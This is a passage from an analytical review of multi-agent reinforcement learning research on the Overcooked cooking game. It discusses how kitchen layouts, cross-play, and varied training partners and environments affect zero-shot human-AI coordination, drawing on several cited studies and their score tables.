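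The participants were young adults looking at a small kitchen on a screen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, recruited a larger sample of 73 people through an online crowd-work platform but tested them in only two layouts. Fontaine and colleagues list the simulated robot as a limitation and want to repeat the work with people cooking alongside a real one. The group later ran tests with real robot arms, but on other tasks. On a grid, a collision delays the players by a time step or two, whereas a person might keep well away from a moving arm or refuse to share a narrow space with it.

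Some evidence comes from a study by Hsu and colleagues, in which 27 people cooked steak with a simulated robot in two household-style kitchens, one shaped like a ∩ and one with a central island. The screen blacked out whatever was outside the player's field of view. In the ∩-shaped kitchen, when the robot took people's limited view into account, they understood what was going on more accurately (p = 0.015) and broke off or corrected their actions less often (p = 0.012). Neither difference was significant in the island kitchen (p = 0.823 and p = 0.636). Hsu and colleagues think this is because the serving counter is on the island, so a person delivering a dish can see the whole kitchen.

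Even without an extreme design, the layout therefore affected at least how much people knew about what the robot was doing. The experiment is less informative about corridors and blocking, because participants chose only their next subtask, and the program then walked them there by the shortest path unless they interrupted it.

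## Whether the layout changes the verdict on an algorithm

The 2021 study did not compare rival algorithms, so it does not show whether changing the layout can change their ranking. If a corridor makes every robot deliver two fewer soups, all the scores fall but the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only if a layout lowers some algorithms' scores more than others, and testing this requires several algorithms as well as several layouts.

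If rankings do change, researchers should test on varied layouts. Whether they should also train agents on varied layouts is a separate question, which depends on whether agents that learn in many kitchens become better partners. The QMDP robot provides no evidence on this because it never trains. Most agents in later Overcooked research do train, usually in a single layout. Zhang and colleagues report more than 700 Overcooked papers on zero-shot coordination (working well with a new partner without practicing together first), and write that almost all of them deal with new partners and neglect new kitchens.

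### Strangers from the same training method

Researchers often test zero-shot coordination without people. They train several agents by self-play, using the same method but different random starting points, and then pair agents from separate training runs. This is called cross-play. If agents score well with their own copies but badly in cross-play, they probably depend on how their copies behave.

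Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents in each of the five standard layouts. The table gives the agents' average scores with the usual training and with a modified version that I describe below. Each soup is worth 20 points. The gaps are based on unrounded scores.

| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Modified: self-play | Modified: cross-play | Modified: gap |
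|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |

Someone who tested only in Asymmetric Advantages would conclude that ordinary self-play prepares agents for strangers. In Coordination Ring, agents trained the same way lose 118 points, about six soups, when paired with strangers. Scores also vary widely around the averages. In Counter Circuit, some pairs of strangers scored about as well as agents paired with copies of themselves, while others failed completely.

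Gessler and colleagues suggest that the two easy layouts have few high-scoring strategies, so agents from separate runs play similarly.

### Unfamiliar states or clashing habits

The same researchers argue that the standard layouts are a poor test of coordination. They attribute most of the failures to an agent reaching a state it never encountered in training, and few to the partners having incompatible plans.

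They illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and names the animal. He can always work it out from the number, whichever button Alice pressed, so they don't need to agree on a code. Bobs trained by self-play still failed with new Alices, because each had learned only about the bulbs its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

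In the modified training, Gessler and colleagues applied this idea to Overcooked by pairing the ten agents with one another and saving every tenth state of their games. Each agent then trained with its own copy again, but started each game from one of the saved states. The researchers repeated the process ten times. Different agents never trained together, so they had no direct way to settle on shared habits. The gap in Forced Coordination nevertheless almost disappeared, and the cross-play score in Coordination Ring doubled.

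This is good evidence that unfamiliar states cause much of the trouble. But gaps of 71 and 44 points remain in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and the experiment can't show whether they come from other unfamiliar states or from clashing habits. The test was also fairly easy, because the saved states came from games between the same ten agents. A partner from outside the group might lead them into states that none of them had produced.

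In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) analyzed mathematically what a player must know about a partner's strategy to respond optimally. They put two partner strategies in the same class if exactly the same responses are best against both. If all the partner's possible strategies fall into one class, the player needs no advance knowledge of the partner.

In one of Lauffer and colleagues' tiny kitchens, an onion must go into the pot exactly one step after a tomato. This kitchen has two classes, depending on which player fetches which vegetable. A second kitchen also has two, because only one player at a time can use a central tile. A simplified Coordination Ring has only one, because a player who is watching can respond optimally whichever way the partner goes around the island. When the researchers blocked the players' view of each other in the first kitchen, the number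 of classes rose from two to six.

So the layout with the largest gap in the table may need no prior agreement. The calculation assumes that both partners play optimally and covers a game of only 11 steps, but it supports the view that the fault lies in the trained agents, not the task. Coordination Ring is still useful as a test because it exposes a fault that a person would run into and that Asymmetric Advantages doesn't reveal.

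The objection about unfamiliar states doesn't apply to the 2021 study, because the QMDP robot can plan from any state of the kitchen, even one it has never been in. More varied training states would not have stopped it from misreading its partner in the corridor.

### When rankings change

To show that layouts change how training methods rank, a study has to compare several methods. Gessler and colleagues compared four in cross-play on six new layouts, where players see only part of the kitchen and one of them may not know the recipe. One method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), trains an agent with a population of self-play agents, including earlier, less skilled versions of them. FCP had the highest average score in four layouts and the lowest in the other two.

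The reversal is less impressive than it sounds. Teams lose points for mistakes in these kitchens, and in three of the four layouts where FCP came first, the other three methods all averaged below zero, which is worse than a team would score by standing still. The clearest contrast is between two other layouts. FCP led by 46 points to 4 in one where a player can give up points to reveal the recipe. In one where a player has to infer the recipe from the partner's choice of ingredients, FCP scored 1 and the modified self-play scored 112. These layouts also have different rules from the standard ones, so the reversal can't be attributed to the floor plan alone.

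In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested four agents with human partners, making only onion soup. They chose the layouts Forced Coordination, where both players must contribute to every soup, and Counter Circuit, where either player can make one alone. The agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, had all trained with populations of simulated partners. The table shows the average results with people, including the number of useful handovers.

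| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Counter Circuit: handovers | Forced Coordination: score | Forced Coordination: handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

HSP came third in Counter Circuit and first in Forced Coordination, while FCP came last in both. HSP's lead over COLE in Forced Coordination is less than four points, a fifth of a soup, and could easily be chance. The gap between HSP and MEP changed more, with HSP 9 points behind in Counter Circuit and 16 ahead in Forced Coordination. But the final sample was only 31 people, and there was one layout of each kind.

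Other comparisons have varied less from layout to layout. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025), the proposed method outperformed three others in all five test layouts when the partner was a simulated human. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026), which Nikolaidis co-wrote, compares a single all-purpose agent with a system that infers what the partner intends and picks a suitable agent from a set of specialists. The system matched or beat the all-purpose agent in six of seven layouts when players could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they couldn't.

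Those seven are the five standard layouts plus two called Large Room and Bothway Coordination. Ni and colleagues did not generate layouts or search for ones where their system does badly, so the result is little evidence of how the system would perform in the kind of corridor where the QMDP robot failed.

### What a good score can hide

The score may not measure cooperation, even where the ranking by score is stable. Biswas and colleagues count a handover when one player's action makes a later action by the other possible, such as putting an onion on a counter for the other to pick up. They call a handover "constructive" if the object contributes to the goal and the players aren't just passing it back and forth.

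In Forced Coordination, teams with more useful handovers scored higher (a correlation of 0.81). In Counter Circuit, the correlation was only 0.19. A person can make soup there while the agent does little, and the team still gets the points.

The comparison between COLE and HSP depends on the layout. When each played with its own copy in Counter Circuit, both scored 120, though COLE averaged 10.2 useful handovers and HSP 1.8. In Forced Coordination, COLE scored 200 with its copy and HSP 100. A researcher who tested only in Counter Circuit would have called them equal by score. The gap in Forced Coordination is limited evidence against HSP, though, because HSP was no longer at a disadvantage there when its partner was human.

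The agents also failed to take up 70% to 98% of the handovers that people started in Counter Circuit, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter in Counter Circuit. HSP and FCP never used the onions, and their teams delivered no soup.

Some of the contrast between the layouts follows from their design. Players in Forced Coordination cannot deliver a soup without handovers, so the score and the number of handovers must rise together. Few handovers in Counter Circuit need not mean poor teamwork, because players can also cooperate without handovers, by each filling a pot and keeping out of each other's way.

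Biswas and colleagues criticize measures of fluency and idle time, citing the 2021 study among others, because these measures are sensitive to the layout and the task. They are right about the sensitivity, which Fontaine and colleagues set out to demonstrate. It becomes a problem when someone compares concurrent motion in two different kitchens and attributes the difference to the robots. Comparing two robots in the same kitchen avoids this problem. Handover counts should also be compared within the same kitchen, because COLE's average with people was six times as high in Forced Coordination as in Counter Circuit.

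### Training in many kitchens

The case for training on varied layouts comes from different experiments. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents by self-play in kitchens generated by a program. They compared these agents with others trained in one layout each, including FCP and E3T. E3T is a form of self-play in which one partner's moves are partly random and the agent learns to predict what its partner will do. Every method used 3 billion training steps.

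On 100 new layouts, FCP and E3T scored zero. Jha and colleagues explain that an agent trained in one kitchen learns movements such as "go to the third cell from the left and interact", which are useless once the pot has moved. The multi-layout agents also had the highest average cross-play score on the five standard layouts, even though, unlike the other agents, they had never trained on them.

The 100 layouts favored the multi-layout agents because the same program had generated those agents' training kitchens. The program takes the walls of a standard layout, places the objects and players at random, and sometimes rotates the result. The test therefore shows that single-layout agents can't cope with rearranged equipment, but not that multi-layout agents can cope with a new floor plan.

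Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for Coordination Ring and 40 for Counter Circuit. Each person played 200-step games with the different agents in random order. E3T, which had trained in these layouts, earned the highest score. The multi-layout agents scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, yet people rated them as better partners than E3T. The difference in ratings was statistically significant for a version of the multi-layout agent that had some extra training in the test layout.

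One likely reason is that the multi-layout agents collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues noticed that these agents got out of the way even when this lowered the score, and suggest that the agents also adapted to people whose strategy was inefficient.

E3T scored higher than the other agents in a kitchen it had trained in, although it was less popular in people's ratings, and it was useless in an unfamiliar kitchen. That failure had more to do with E3T's lack of training there than with any feature of the layout. E3T might have done well in many of the 100 kitchens if it had trained in each of them. Layout mattered in a different way in the 2021 study, where the robot had no familiar kitchens.

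Extra training in one layout also had a price. It improved cross-play there but made the agents worse in new kitchens.

Varied training doesn't guarantee success either. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, introduced a benchmark that tests agents with unknown partners in unfamiliar layouts, because earlier work had typically tested them only in their training environment or with their training partners. Jha and colleagues note that the agents in the 2025 paper coped poorly when both the partner and the layout were new. They also point out that the benchmark's training layouts can include impossible ones, which the repair program in the 2021 study is meant to prevent.

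### Varied partners as well

Zhang and colleagues found a task where training on varied layouts was not enough to prepare agents for new partners. Two agents on a grid earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions did well in new positions with a familiar partner, but worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. Moving the goals around evidently didn't stop each pair from developing its own way of choosing between them.

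Similar habits appeared in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had trained separately across many layouts and put each in the same corner of Coordination Ring, holding an onion. Some set off clockwise and others counterclockwise.

Their remedy used this variety. They trained six agents across many layouts and kept early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then trained with all these partners, again across many layouts, while learning to predict the next state of the kitchen. It learned to treat skilled and unskilled partners differently. In one example from Coordination Ring, one pot holds two onions, a nearer pot holds one, and the agent is carrying an onion. With a skilled partner, it usually adds its onion to the nearer pot, which the partner will probably finish filling. With a less skilled partner, it tends to complete the other pot, so that at least one soup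 starts cooking.

In the test, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five. Four of those had trained in the test layout, and the fifth was the multi-layout agent from Jha and colleagues. Participants also found the new agent more adaptable and less frustrating.

The six did not include E3T, which had beaten the multi-layout agent when paired with people in the same two kitchens, so it's unclear which of the two would win. Variety doesn't account for all of the improvement, because cross-play scores fell clearly when Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task.

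Adding variety to training can hurt performance. When Jha and colleagues combined their varied layouts with E3T's partly random partner, the average cross-play score on the standard layouts fell from 131 to 28. They blame the extra noise in training and think that larger networks and longer training might help.

Zhang and colleagues write that nobody had successfully combined the two kinds of variety before, but at least one group, You and colleagues, had already done so. They trained an agent on 6,000 generated layouts with earlier versions of itself as partners, concentrating on the combinations of partner and layout where the team scored lowest. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way to select partners and layouts together.

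The tests with people covered fewer layouts than the training did. Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both ran their human tests only on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The multi-layout agents had trained in kitchens with the same walls as these two, though not in those exact kitchens.
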